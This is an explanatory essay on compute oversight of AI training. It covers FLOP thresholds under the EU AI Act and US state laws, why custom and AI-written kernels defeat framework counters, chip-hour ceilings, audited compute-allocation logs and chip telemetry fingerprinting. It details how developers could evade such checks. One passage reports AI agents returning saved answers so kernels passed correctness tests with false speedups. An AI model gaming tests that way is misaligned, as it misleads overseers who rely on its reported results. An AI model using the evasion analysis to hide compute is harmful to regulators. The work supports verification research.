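# Compute oversight and custom low-level code: which checks on AI chips still work when the developer controls the software

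## How a program reaches an AI chip, and who can change it

Developers train and run AI models on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), installed by the thousand in data centres. The processing power of these chips is usually called "compute". Governments have begun to base AI rules on compute because a large training run needs a lot of electricity and costly equipment that few firms make. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. From October 2023 until its repeal in January 2025, a United States executive order required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ operations. Both rules relied on figures that the developer supplied. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that neither jurisdiction set up an independent technical way to check them.

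Some proposed checks would log the standard software in which developers write AI models, some would read the chip's own instruments, and others would meter the electricity from outside. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) nonetheless lists both the classification and the verification of computing workloads as unsolved. These problems are hard because a verifier, meaning the regulator, auditor or treaty partner who checks a developer's claims, mostly learns about a computation through software and hardware that the developer controls. A skilled developer can rewrite much of that software. Whether a check works therefore depends on where it takes its reading along the path from program to circuit, and on who can alter the path at that point.

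### Training, inference and FLOP

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, arranged in matrices. To process text, the software splits it into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and multiplies those lists by one weight matrix after another. One trip through all the matrices is a forward pass. Inference, the use of a finished model, consists only of forward passes. Training sets the weights. Each training step runs a forward pass, measures how wrong the model's prediction was, and runs a backward pass, which calculates how every weight should change to reduce the error.

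A FLOP, the unit for counting this work, is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. Multiplying a batch of n tokens, each a list of k numbers, by a weight matrix with k rows and m columns produces n × m entries. Each entry takes k multiplications and about k additions, so the whole multiplication takes roughly 2nkm FLOP. For example, one step in DeepSeek-V3, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, turns a list of 7,168 numbers per token into a list of 4,096 (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Kernel Optimization*). The matrix for that step holds about 29 million weights, so the step takes about 59 million FLOP per token, or 59 billion for a batch of 1,000 tokens.

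Training roughly triples this figure. The forward step is Y = XW, where X is the inputs and W is the weights. The backward pass uses a matrix G, which records how the error would change if each entry of Y changed, to compute two more products. GWᵀ carries the error signal back to the previous layer, and XᵀG gives the change to make to the weights. Both products involve the same three dimensions as the forward step, so each also takes 2nkm FLOP. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calls the three multiplications Fprop, Dgrad and Wgrad.

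A common rule of thumb is therefore about 2 FLOP per weight per token for inference and about 6 for training. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By this rule, training took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about a third of the European threshold. The rule leaves out some smaller terms, and the true count also depends on the training method. Recomputing intermediate results to save memory adds arithmetic, while fine-tuning a small add-on with the main weights frozen skips most of the Wgrad work.

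Training and inference are harder to separate than their arithmetic alone would indicate. Reinforcement learning is a training method in which the model produces answers and then learns from their scores. Producing the answers is inference, so a facility in the middle of such a run may spend much of its time on forward passes. A rule that permits inference and restricts training has to specify whether this work counts as training before anyone tries to measure it.

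### One multiplication, from framework to circuit

Developers write most AI models in standard software frameworks such as PyTorch or JAX. To run the multiplication above on an Nvidia GPU, a developer writes a single line in the framework. The framework checks that the matrix sizes are compatible and looks up a routine for that operation on that chip. At this point the software still has nearly everything a verifier would want to know, including the model's structure, the size of each matrix, the number of steps so far, and whether a backward pass follows. A logging tool could apply the 2nkm formula to every matrix multiplication and keep a running total. But the framework is open-source and runs under the developer's account, so the developer can edit or bypass it.

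The routine that the framework looks up is a kernel, a small program for the chip's arithmetic units. Programmers write kernels in languages such as Nvidia's CUDA or the higher-level Triton and TileLang. A compiler translates them into machine instructions, using an intermediate language called PTX on Nvidia chips. A verifier could record each compiled kernel's hash, a short number computed from the file that changes if the file does. Comparing this hash with a list of known hashes would identify the kernel only if it is already on the list.

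The chip vendor compiles code for common operations in advance. Nvidia supplies cuBLAS, a library of ready-made matrix-multiplication kernels, and PyTorch normally calls it. A log of these library calls would record the dimensions of every multiplication in a uniform format, and it would come from closed code that the developer did not write. Stapleton (2026), in *Reverse Engineering the CUDA Software Stack*, notes that nearly all GPU computing passes through Nvidia's software and that its compiler, driver library and mathematics libraries are proprietary. Developers do not have to use these components. They can write a custom kernel in place of a library routine, and Stapleton has built an independent machine-code toolchain for one Nvidia chip, the GB10.

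The next layer is the driver, the software on the host computer that passes work to the chip and reads its state. It reserves memory, copies the kernel and the matrices across, and places the job in a queue. A verifier could record how many jobs the driver launched, when, and how much memory they took. Most of the information about the program's purpose has been lost by this stage, because the driver handles a kernel as a block of machine code and can run it without any indication of whether it belongs to a training step.

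The driver is also the usual route for activity counters, the readings a chip reports about itself. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, use nine of them, sampled once a second: processor utilisation, memory utilisation, memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic in each direction between chip and host. Every Nvidia GPU since the Pascal generation supplies these, and polling them does not measurably slow the work. Collecting finer detail adds more overhead. Rahman and Tajdari put the overhead of one scheme that reads per-kernel counters through a debugging profiler at 1,200 to 5,300 per cent, which no data centre would accept permanently.

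On the chip itself, firmware, which is software from the vendor, starts the device and controls how it operates. A verifier could request an attestation from it, which is a signed statement about the device's identity and the software it started with. Firmware also gives access to a further set of counters. Ansari lists those already present on Nvidia's H100, which cover FLOP, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic on the chip's links. Nvidia built them for debugging, and Ansari rates them the weakest basis for metering against a determined adversary.

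Finally, the circuits do the multiplication. The kernel has divided the matrices into tiles, and it moves each tile from the chip's main memory into a small, fast memory beside the arithmetic units, which multiply and add until the result is complete. As the transistors switch, the chip draws current and gives off heat. A verifier with a meter on the power supply could record the current without relying on the software. But the meter would only measure energy use over time, and a chip that draws power isn't necessarily running AI, since other programs, such as climate simulations, draw power too.

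Cloud companies' billing records are another source of information, outside the stack. They show which chips a customer used and for how many chip-hours (one chip in use for one hour), along with network layout and bandwidth. Ansari considers this layer deployable today. Its coverage is incomplete because each provider holds records only for its own customers, and a developer that uses its own data centre has no cloud bill for that use.

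Verifiers can learn a lot from records taken near the framework, but those records are easy to change. Closer to the chip, records become harder to falsify but also harder to interpret.

### Three levels of control

We use "evader" to mean any developer who wants to hide work from a verifier. We sort evaders into three levels by how much of this path they control, and each level includes the ones below it.

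A tenant is a customer who rents chips and controls only the programs that run on them. Rahman and Tajdari define their cloud tenant this way, with control of ordinary user software but not of the host's operating system, the hypervisor (which divides one machine among several customers) or the hardware. That control is enough to replace the framework, the compiler and every library.

Someone who controls the host can also change the driver and the rest of the software on the machine. An operator, meaning whoever runs the machines and controls their software, has this control. The standard case is a company with its own data centre. Most readings leave the chip through host software, so an operator can withhold or falsify them. Rahman and Tajdari say their results, including their headline accuracy of 98.2 per cent, apply to an operator only if the hardware stops anyone from switching off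 the counters or tampering with their values, and from feeding invented readings into the monitor's channel. They add that software alone can enforce neither condition.

Control of the device means being able to alter its firmware or hardware. An obvious example is a state with physical access to the chips, a laboratory and time. For this reason, Ansari separates commercial, non-state and nation-state adversaries, and argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident rather than impossible, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear safeguards.

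| Layer | Who usually writes or designs it | Lowest level of control that can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Open-source projects, the developer | Program |
| Compiler | Chip vendor, open-source projects | Program |
| Library | Chip vendor | Program |
| Driver and other host software | Chip vendor, operator | Host |
| Firmware | Chip vendor | Device |
| Circuit | Chip designer | Device |

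The levels only roughly match the types of evader. A company with its own data centre also has physical access, but it is usually limited to the host level because the chips accept only firmware signed by the vendor, opening thousands of chips is expensive, and an employee may disclose it. Rental terms also vary. A customer who rents a bare machine, or a virtual machine with the chip attached directly to it, often installs the driver as well. That customer counts as an operator for the purpose of judging a check, regardless of the contract.

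An evader can also defeat a check without falsifying a reading, by changing the work so that an accurate reading leads to the wrong conclusion. For example, a tenant cannot tamper with the power sensor on a rented chip but does choose the program whose power it measures. Rahman and Tajdari tested this kind of evasion with 20 families of disguised training. They argue that physics limits it for both tenants and operators, because a backward pass takes about twice the arithmetic of a forward pass, and that arithmetic requires energy. New code can therefore change when and how the arithmetic happens more easily than it can remove it.

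The usefulness of a proposed check depends on the lowest level of control that can defeat it, whether by falsifying a record or by reshaping the work. If control of the program is enough, the check relies on the goodwill of every tenant, though it may still catch mistakes and help honest developers keep their records in order. If defeating it takes control of the host, the check can serve a cloud company that polices its customers, but it fails against a developer who owns the data center. If only control of the device defeats it, the remaining questions are how hard tampering is and how likely it is to be noticed.

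### Custom kernels are ordinary engineering

Honest developers often go beyond the standard libraries to save money, so a verifier can't treat every unfamiliar kernel as a warning sign. Kernels are among the main factors in the cost of training and serving large models, according to *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), a paper with authors at Snowflake and Carnegie Mellon University. It also reports that the best kernels still take expert teams months for each new chip design, and that Nvidia's own production kernels fall well short of the hardware's limits for many matrix sizes. A developer that spends hundreds of millions on chips therefore has a strong reason to try to write faster ones.

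DeepSeek has documented its own low-level code in unusual detail. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) explains that the company trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market on which the links between chips in one machine run at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. The slower links were a problem because V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks. These sit on different chips, so every mixture-of-experts layer has to move data across the cluster and back. On slow links, the arithmetic units would sit idle while they waited for that data.

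DeepSeek's engineers responded to the slow links at several layers of the software. They built their own training framework. They avoided one standard way of splitting a model across chips because it depends heavily on those links, and they scheduled the work so that data for one part of a batch travelled while the chips computed another. They also made the slow links tolerable by writing their own communication kernels, partly with customised PTX instructions, a level below the language most GPU programmers use. These kernels take up 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, a loss of arithmetic capacity that DeepSeek judged worthwhile. DeepSeek then published both the method and the communication library, and nothing in the account suggests that it tried to hide the training run.

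That was in late 2024, and DeepSeek's report on its next major model, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes a much wider replacement of standard parts. The model would have needed hundreds of small operations if built from standard PyTorch ones, so DeepSeek replaced the vast majority with fused kernels written in TileLang. A fused kernel combines several operations, so it reads and writes memory less often. DeepSeek also replaced cuBLAS throughout with its own library, DeepGEMM, for reproducibility rather than speed. It wanted a token to give bit-for-bit the same output wherever it sat in a batch, which cuBLAS cannot guarantee, so that engineers could reproduce and debug a run. A verifier who hopes to repeat a developer's work and compare the results would want the same property, so in this respect the custom library is better for oversight than the standard one.

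Other changes in V4 are less helpful to a verifier, though equally innocent. One kernel combines communication and arithmetic, and runs 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as strong unfused versions on general inference work. DeepSeek observes that fusion this aggressive loads the arithmetic units, memory and network so heavily at once that the chip's power limit becomes the bottleneck. An honest optimisation can therefore change a workload's physical signature. Another change moves most of the checks that accompany each kernel call from Python, the language of the framework, into generated code. This cuts the overhead per call from tens or hundreds of microseconds to less than one, but it also leaves less code in the layer where a logging tool is easiest to attach.

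Honest developers routinely use custom kernels, so a verifier learns almost nothing about cheating from finding them. Banning them would not be worthwhile, because it would give up gains on the scale of those just described to protect a log. A check has to work with custom kernels present or apply only to developers who agree not to use them.

### Kernels written by AI models

During 2026 it has become much harder to argue that all this applies only to a handful of firms on the grounds that few people can write a good kernel.

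Luo and colleagues, at the Shenzhen company Intellifusion, had AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write three demanding kernels for Nvidia's B200 chip. People set up the workflow, supplied references and redirected the search when it stalled, but they did not write, edit or review the kernel code. The agents used about 1.9 billion input and output tokens. The resulting kernels ran between 93 and 1,101 times as fast as plain PyTorch versions, but this overstates the gain because the PyTorch versions were reference implementations that nobody would deploy. The official evaluation of a 2026 kernel-writing contest provides a more realistic comparison. One of the three kernels ran 1.71 times as fast as FlashInfer, an established library of optimised kernels, while the best entry in the track where humans and agents worked together reached 1.68. Luo and colleagues conclude that this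 work does not always require deep expertise in GPU programming.

They also report that in early runs the agents sometimes produced false speedups of more than 1,000 times. The kernels passed every correctness test by returning answers they had saved earlier, so verifiers cannot treat a correct output as proof that the chip did the arithmetic.

*KernelBench-Verified* (2026) provides contrary evidence. It tested seven leading models on a stricter version of a standard benchmark, with closer correctness checks and a faster PyTorch baseline. No model beat PyTorch on average at any level of difficulty, and the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's speed to 0.88 times. These results justify caution about inflated claims, but I doubt that they should reassure a verifier much.

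A developer who only wanted to avoid the standard library, not beat it, could accept the average of 0.88, which makes a run about 14 per cent longer. Agents that search for a long time do much better than that average. *CompoundingKernel* (Dumoulin, 2026) describes a system that ran more than a thousand agents at once and started with no example kernels. By November 2026 it had a correct kernel for all 235 problems in a benchmark for the B200. On the 209 problems with public rankings, its kernels ran 4.40 times as fast as the benchmark's reference versions.

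Industry accounts support this. At an AMD event in July 2026, Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, described how one engineer connected a rack of AMD's MI355X chips to Claude, told it to get the machine working and left for the weekend. Performance on Anthropic's leading model rose throughout, according to Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* (2026), and Anthropic declined AMD's offer of engineering help. In November, Downing's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (2026) reported the company's claim that the move to AMD chips took about three days instead of up to 12 months, with the model writing almost all the kernels. The claim comes from a presentation to investors, according to the Chinese technology outlet 快科技's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026), and it covers only prompt processing, which is part of inference, not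 training, for one internal model. Even with these limits, a few days of machine time did work for which companies used to budget months of specialists' time.

Language models may also take over the job of the conventional compiler. *AI as a Compiler* (Costa, Castes and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether they can do this for Triton kernels.

The lowest-level code is now easier to write, so a regulator should assume that any serious developer, and many less serious ones, can replace every layer down to the library. This affects only control of the program. An AI model that writes excellent kernels does not give a tenant control of the driver or give an operator the vendor's signing key.

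### Developers that own the whole stack

Some of the largest developers are both vendor and user of their chips, a case the three levels don't cover. Google designs its own AI chips, the TPUs, and writes both their compiler and the JAX framework on top of it. Meta uses its own MTIA accelerators alongside Nvidia and AMD chips. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mix to a wish to cut costs and avoid dependence on one vendor.

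A developer that designs its own chips controls them from the start and doesn't need to break into anything. It writes the firmware and decides which counters exist and what they report. If the chip signs an attestation, the developer holds the signing key or at least chose it. A verifier inspecting an Nvidia customer can rely on Nvidia as a third party whose interests differ from the customer's, but if the verifier is inspecting Google's use of its own TPUs, the signature comes from Google itself.

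AMD's customers fall somewhere in between. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, notes that AMD's compiler and most of its kernels are open source, so a developer can modify them instead of writing replacements, but the firmware and silicon remain AMD's.

States can close the same gap through a domestic vendor. DeepSeek tested its fused communication kernel on Huawei's Ascend chips as well as Nvidia's. Huawei has said that its chips were used for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. A treaty partner inspecting a site that uses such chips would have to decide how far to trust firmware from a company in the inspected country. Nvidia's customers abroad have the reverse problem, since their chips' firmware comes from an American company. A treaty that relies on attestation will need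 to address both problems, such as through joint inspection of the firmware or instruments that neither vendor built.

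## Checking reported compute totals and software logs

The easiest check is to ask the developer how much compute it used and how it calculated the figure, then compare the answer with other records. The verifier doesn't need to examine the chips. How useful the figure is as evidence depends on how it was calculated, because some methods rely on software that custom kernels replace, while others need little more than the number of chips and the length of the run.

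### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, so the provider has to evaluate the model, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or make images or video from text. The Commission chose compute because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that providers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission also calls compute an imperfect proxy and allows exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech does not count as general-purpose.

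A provider must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the higher threshold and keep records of how it estimated its compute, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Under the Act, the two weeks can begin before training ends, as soon as the provider knows that the run will meet the threshold.

The total covers more than the main training run. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* lists pre-training (the long first stage on general data), fine-tuning and synthetic data generation among the activities that count. Generating synthetic data means running an existing model to write training material for a new one, so the chips do only inference. A verifier who looked only at the training cluster, or counted only work with a backward pass, would miss this compute.

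Providers may use any method that is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported estimate, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A provider could therefore report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith when the true total was 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the 10²⁵ threshold. The true total could exceed the threshold whenever the reported figure is above about 7.7 × 10²⁴, so an auditor with limited time should start with those reports.

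The American state laws set their compute threshold ten times higher. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations to train, including later fine-tuning. These developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same threshold. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. In both states, the compute figure mainly determines whether a developer is covered. SB 53 does not require developers to publish the figure or show how they calculated it.

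California is still working out how to apply its law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that the state's choices will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. One easy improvement would be for companies to publish their compute totals. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) points out that the companies already know how much compute each model took and could release the figures right away. Outsiders could then compare each figure with the model's size and the company's stock of chips, though publication wouldn't prove the figure correct.

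The European threshold may also change. According to Ansari, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommended raising it to 10²⁶ in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Ansari notes that training compute for leading models has doubled about every six months. A higher threshold would leave fewer developers to check, and they would be the ones with the most engineers available to replace standard software.

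### Estimating a total from the model's design

The Commission accepts two kinds of compute estimate. An architecture-based estimate is a count of operations derived from the model's design, for example using the rule of 6 FLOP per weight per token. A hardware-based estimate is the number of chips multiplied by the running time, the chip's peak speed and the utilisation (the share of peak speed that the run achieved). Developers can also automate the architecture-based method by having the framework count operations as the model runs.

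Custom kernels don't affect a compute estimate based on the model's design, because the 2nkm formula for a matrix multiplication applies no matter who wrote the code. A verifier with access to the finished model can count its weights and, in a mixture-of-experts model, work out how many of them each token uses. But the verifier can't determine the number of training tokens from the finished weights, so that factor in the estimate has to come from the developer's data records.

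The simple rule also assumes a single, uninterrupted pass through the training data. Work repeated after a hardware failure needs its own entry in the total, and so does reinforcement learning, where a model may generate many answers for each update to its weights. An auditor should ask for the individual entries as well as the total.

### Why a framework counter misses custom kernels

PyTorch includes a counter of floating-point operations called FlopCounterMode. As a model runs, PyTorch breaks each step into named basic operators, such as "mm" for a matrix multiplication, and a component called the dispatcher sends each operator to a suitable kernel. The counter intercepts operators at the dispatcher, looks up each name in a table of formulas, applies the formula to the sizes of the matrices and adds the result to a running total. The table covers matrix multiplications, convolutions (common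 in image models) and the standard forms of attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to the others.

If the table has no formula for an operator, the counter adds nothing. This hardly matters for most missing operators, such as element-by-element addition, because they make up a tiny part of the arithmetic. But a custom kernel that multiplies matrices under its own name is missing from the table too. For example, one step in DeepSeek-V3 needs 59 billion FLOP for a batch of 1,000 tokens. The counter adds 59 billion if the step uses PyTorch's standard multiplication, but zero if it uses a kernel with no formula, even though the chip does the same work.

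PyTorch lets developers register FLOP formulas for their own operators. The total can then be complete, but part of it comes from formulas the developer wrote. Similarly, JAX's compiler can estimate the FLOP in a whole program, but it can't do so for an opaque custom kernel, so Pallas, JAX's language for writing kernels, lets the kernel's author attach an estimate. This estimate is meant to help the compiler schedule work, and the compiler accepts it without checking.

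This could distort even an honest developer's count. If a run used custom kernels as heavily as DeepSeek's V4 run did, a counter with only the built-in formulas could miss most of the arithmetic. If kernels without a formula performed 90 per cent of the arithmetic, a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be counted as 5 × 10²⁴, half the European threshold.

The count can also be too high, because the counter applies a formula to an operator's name and matrix sizes and doesn't measure what the circuits do. If the counter had a formula for a kernel that returns a saved answer, like those Luo and colleagues' agents produced in early runs, it would still count the full computation.

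A low total from a framework counter is weak evidence that a run was small, because the counter can miss kernels it has no formula for. The evidence is stronger if the developer also supplies a profile of how long each kernel ran. If the kernels without a formula took 2 per cent of the chip time, the counter has probably missed little, but if they took 60 per cent, the total is close to useless. Even with a profile, the verifier has to assume that the developer wants the count to be right, because a developer who controls the program can change it.

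### The chip-hour ceiling

An estimate based on the number of chips and the running time doesn't use the framework. Suppose a developer runs 20,000 Nvidia H100s for 90 days. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the run uses about 1.56 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. Nvidia rates the SXM version of the H100, the usual one in large clusters, at about 989 trillion FLOP per second for dense 16-bit arithmetic. The data sheet lists a figure twice as high, which applies only to matrices with zeros in a particular pattern. Multiplying the chip-seconds by the dense rate gives about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the most that these chips could do in that time at that precision.

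Real runs stay well below the ceiling because chips wait for data, for one another and for repairs. At 40 per cent utilisation, the total is about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is six times the European threshold but below the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which the developer would need about 65 per cent utilisation to reach.

Custom kernels affect this calculation only through utilisation. If better kernels raised utilisation from 40 to 50 per cent, the total would rise to about 7.7 × 10²⁵, and the estimate of a verifier who had assumed 40 per cent would be a fifth too low. But a kernel can't push the arithmetic units past their rated speed, so the ceiling holds whatever code the developer runs, and the verifier can calculate it without seeing that code.

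The precision of the arithmetic does change the ceiling. Chips multiply 8-bit numbers faster than 16-bit numbers, and the H100 can do about 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second. That raises the ceiling for the same 20,000 chips to about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations, so the run would cross 10²⁶ if the chips averaged roughly a third of peak speed. A verifier who doesn't know which precision a run used has to use the ceiling for the fastest format the chip supports.

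DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours for pre-training DeepSeek-V3 on H800s, which have the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100. At 16-bit precision, the chips could have done at most about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, just under the European threshold. But DeepSeek did most of the large multiplications in 8 bits, which raises the maximum to 1.9 × 10²⁵, well over the threshold. Chip-hours alone are therefore enough to place V3 under the threshold if the 16-bit maximum applies, but not if the 8-bit one does. The estimate from the model's design is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which puts V3 below the threshold if the token count is right. It implies that the chips ran at about 35 per cent of their 16-bit peak, or 17 per cent of their 8-bit peak, and either is believable.

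Comparing the two estimates is probably the best use a verifier can make of self-reported figures. If the implied utilisation is above 100 per cent, some chip-hours are missing or the token count is too high. If it is 5 per cent, perhaps the run went badly, the chips were doing other work, or the developer left out some of the training. Either result gives the verifier a specific question to ask, though neither proves cheating. The developer also has to state how it defines utilisation, since some engineers count only the arithmetic that the model's design requires and others also count arithmetic the chip repeats to save memory.

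The chip-hours need a reliable source too. For rented chips, the cloud company's billing records provide one. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a regulatory threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A customer could get around this by splitting its work between providers. In a developer's own data centre, the record comes from the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, and whoever controls the host can alter that record. Meters built into the chip might one day remove the need to rely on it.

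The number of chips is easier to check independently, from purchase records and a physical count. The repealed American executive order made some use of this by setting a threshold for clusters as well as one for training runs. The cluster threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second, with fast networking between the machines. At 16-bit precision that is about 100,000 H100s, which could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in less than 12 days at peak speed or about 29 days at 40 per cent utilisation.

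A legal threshold applies to a single model, but a large developer uses its chips to run experiments, serve customers and train several models at once. To work out one model's training total from a chip count, a verifier needs to know how the developer divided up the chips.

### Audited disclosure of compute allocation

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of AI, proposed that companies disclose this division and submit it to an outside audit. Lifland (2026) made the general case in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, and a week later Dean and Larsen (2026) published a design in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. All three want companies to deliberately slow the development of more capable AI, which they call pacing. A company might promise to use no more than 15 per cent of its compute to make models more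 capable, and its rivals would want proof before they did the same.

Under Dean and Larsen's design, the company logs every job in one database, recording the chip-hours used, the chip type and the time window. The other fields depend on the kind of work.

| Kind of work | User | Content | Links to other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner of the job | Code and datasets | Jobs and AI agents that it started; the agent that started it |
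| Serving customers | Customer's access key or login | Model, number of tokens, transcript | Whether the material feeds into training |
| Internal use of models | Access key | Model, number of tokens, transcript | Whether the material feeds into training; research jobs launched |
| Monitoring | Owner of the job | Model, number of tokens, transcript | The jobs it monitors |

The log omits transcripts covered by a zero-data-retention agreement, under which the company keeps no copy of the text. The links between jobs matter because AI agents now start many research jobs themselves, and an auditor who found a suspicious job would want to trace it to a person or project.

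Custom kernels don't distort the log's totals, because the log measures chip-hours. A job that occupies 1,000 chips for a day adds 24,000 chip-hours whether it runs on cuBLAS or on code that nobody outside the company has seen. But faster kernels let the company do more research per chip-hour, so a cap on chip-hours becomes looser as the kernels improve.

The company then converts its different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. The conversion ratio again depends on numerical precision, since one chip may be twice as fast as another in 16-bit arithmetic and four times as fast in a format with fewer bits. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish the ratios they use.

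AI classifiers and human staff next sort the jobs by purpose. Work counts as capabilities research if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also helps safety. This includes training, experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, and internal use of models for any of these. Dean and Larsen admit that the category is hard to define precisely and has many edge cases. In their example of a company that isn't pacing, capabilities research takes 64 per cent of compute, serving customers 19, idle chips 7, misuse filters 4 and other research 4. The remaining 2 per cent is customer traffic that the company later trains on, which brings the capabilities share to 66 per cent. In their example of a pacing company, the capabilities share falls to 20 per cent and serving customers rises to 51.

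The company would publish the result, perhaevery two weeks, along with its method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. AI companies' public statements often lack such details. *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims about AI models from 12 developers and rated only 21 per cent directly verifiable. Ambiguous wording and incomplete descriptions of method were among the main reasons. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that SB 53 already requires. They want to move it as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as financial reports, partly because a chief executive who could be penalised for a false figure would have reason to check it internally.

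### How much the audit could establish

Lifland divides the auditor's task into confirming that the compute the auditor can see is allocated as claimed and confirming that no other compute exists.

The auditor can read the code, datasets and transcripts attached to each logged job. Custom kernels don't prevent this check, because the auditor is judging the project's purpose and doesn't need the framework to recognise each operation. Dean and Larsen also want each disclosure to describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company has labelled as non-capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be drawn. If a tenth of the compute under that label belonged under capabilities, 30 independent draws would include at least one mislabelled project about 96 per cent of the time. If the mislabelled share were a hundredth, the chance would be only 26 per cent, though it would rise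 to 84 per cent over six disclosures, or about three months. These odds assume that the descriptions are accurate and that a reader would recognise a mislabelled project. Such recognition is far from certain, because many cases are borderline.

Sampling the log can't reveal jobs that never entered it, so the auditor also needs an inventory of the company's chips. For example, 20,000 chips provide 6.72 million chip-hours in two weeks, and the logged jobs and idle time have to add up to that total. If idle time is 7 per cent, the auditor has no code or transcript to inspect for about 470,000 chip-hours. Evidence from outside the log, such as power readings, would be most useful for checking those hours. Lifland's best guess is that nearly all pacing proposals require checks on the inventory as well as the allocation.

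Dean and Larsen judge that their baseline version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong motive to cheat. The company builds and runs the logging system and controls the hosts beneath it, so it could omit or alter entries. They argue that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6 per cent even under that pressure. This figure is an estimate for a proposed system, not a measurement from a working audit. They published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and Larsen and Dean (2026), in the version on the group's blog, say they are "not very confident in any given detail". Lifland rates his confidence in the general case as medium.

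An error of 6 per cent could be tolerable for some rules and not for others. If that means 6 per cent of all the company's compute, a company that reported using 15 per cent for capabilities research, the most its cap allows, might really be using 21 per cent. That is 40 per cent more than the cap but still far below the 66 per cent in the example without pacing. An auditor could tell that the company had slowed down, but not by exactly how much.

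The same error looks worse when compared with a threshold for single models. For the cluster of 20,000 H100s, 6 per cent of a 90-day total at 40 per cent utilisation is about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took. For a company with the equivalent of a million H100s, 6 per cent is 60,000 chips, which could perform about 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at the same utilisation. That is enough to train a model above the Californian threshold. At the largest companies, an audit that allows a percentage error in the total therefore can't replace a check on individual training runs.

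An earlier proposal from the same group would make the classification easier to audit. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) suggested that companies devote at least 70 per cent of compute to serving outside customers and at least 25 per cent to safety research, and publish nearly all the code and outputs of that research. Auditors wouldn't have to decide whether a project was really about safety, because a company would gain little from passing off secret capabilities work as safety research if it had to publish the results. But these minimums would leave at most 5 per cent for everything else, so an error of six percentage points would exceed that entire allowance.

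## Fingerprinting work from the chip's own activity counters

A company's job log can't show an auditor what the chips did during hours recorded as idle, or whether a job labelled as inference was really training. Each chip's activity counters could help with both, because they respond to whatever the chip is doing, no matter who wrote the program. Workload fingerprinting uses the counter readings to infer the kind of computation. Researchers have shown that these readings are enough to recognise most training, but it is much harder to ensure that a verifier receives the readings the chip produced.

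### What the counters measure

Rahman and Tajdari take their nine counters from the Nvidia Management Library (NVML), which reads the chip through the driver. Some of the counters' names are misleading. GPU utilisation is the share of recent time in which at least one kernel was running, so it can be 100 per cent while most of the arithmetic units are idle. Memory utilisation is the share of time the chip spent reading or writing its main memory, and a separate counter gives the amount of memory in use.

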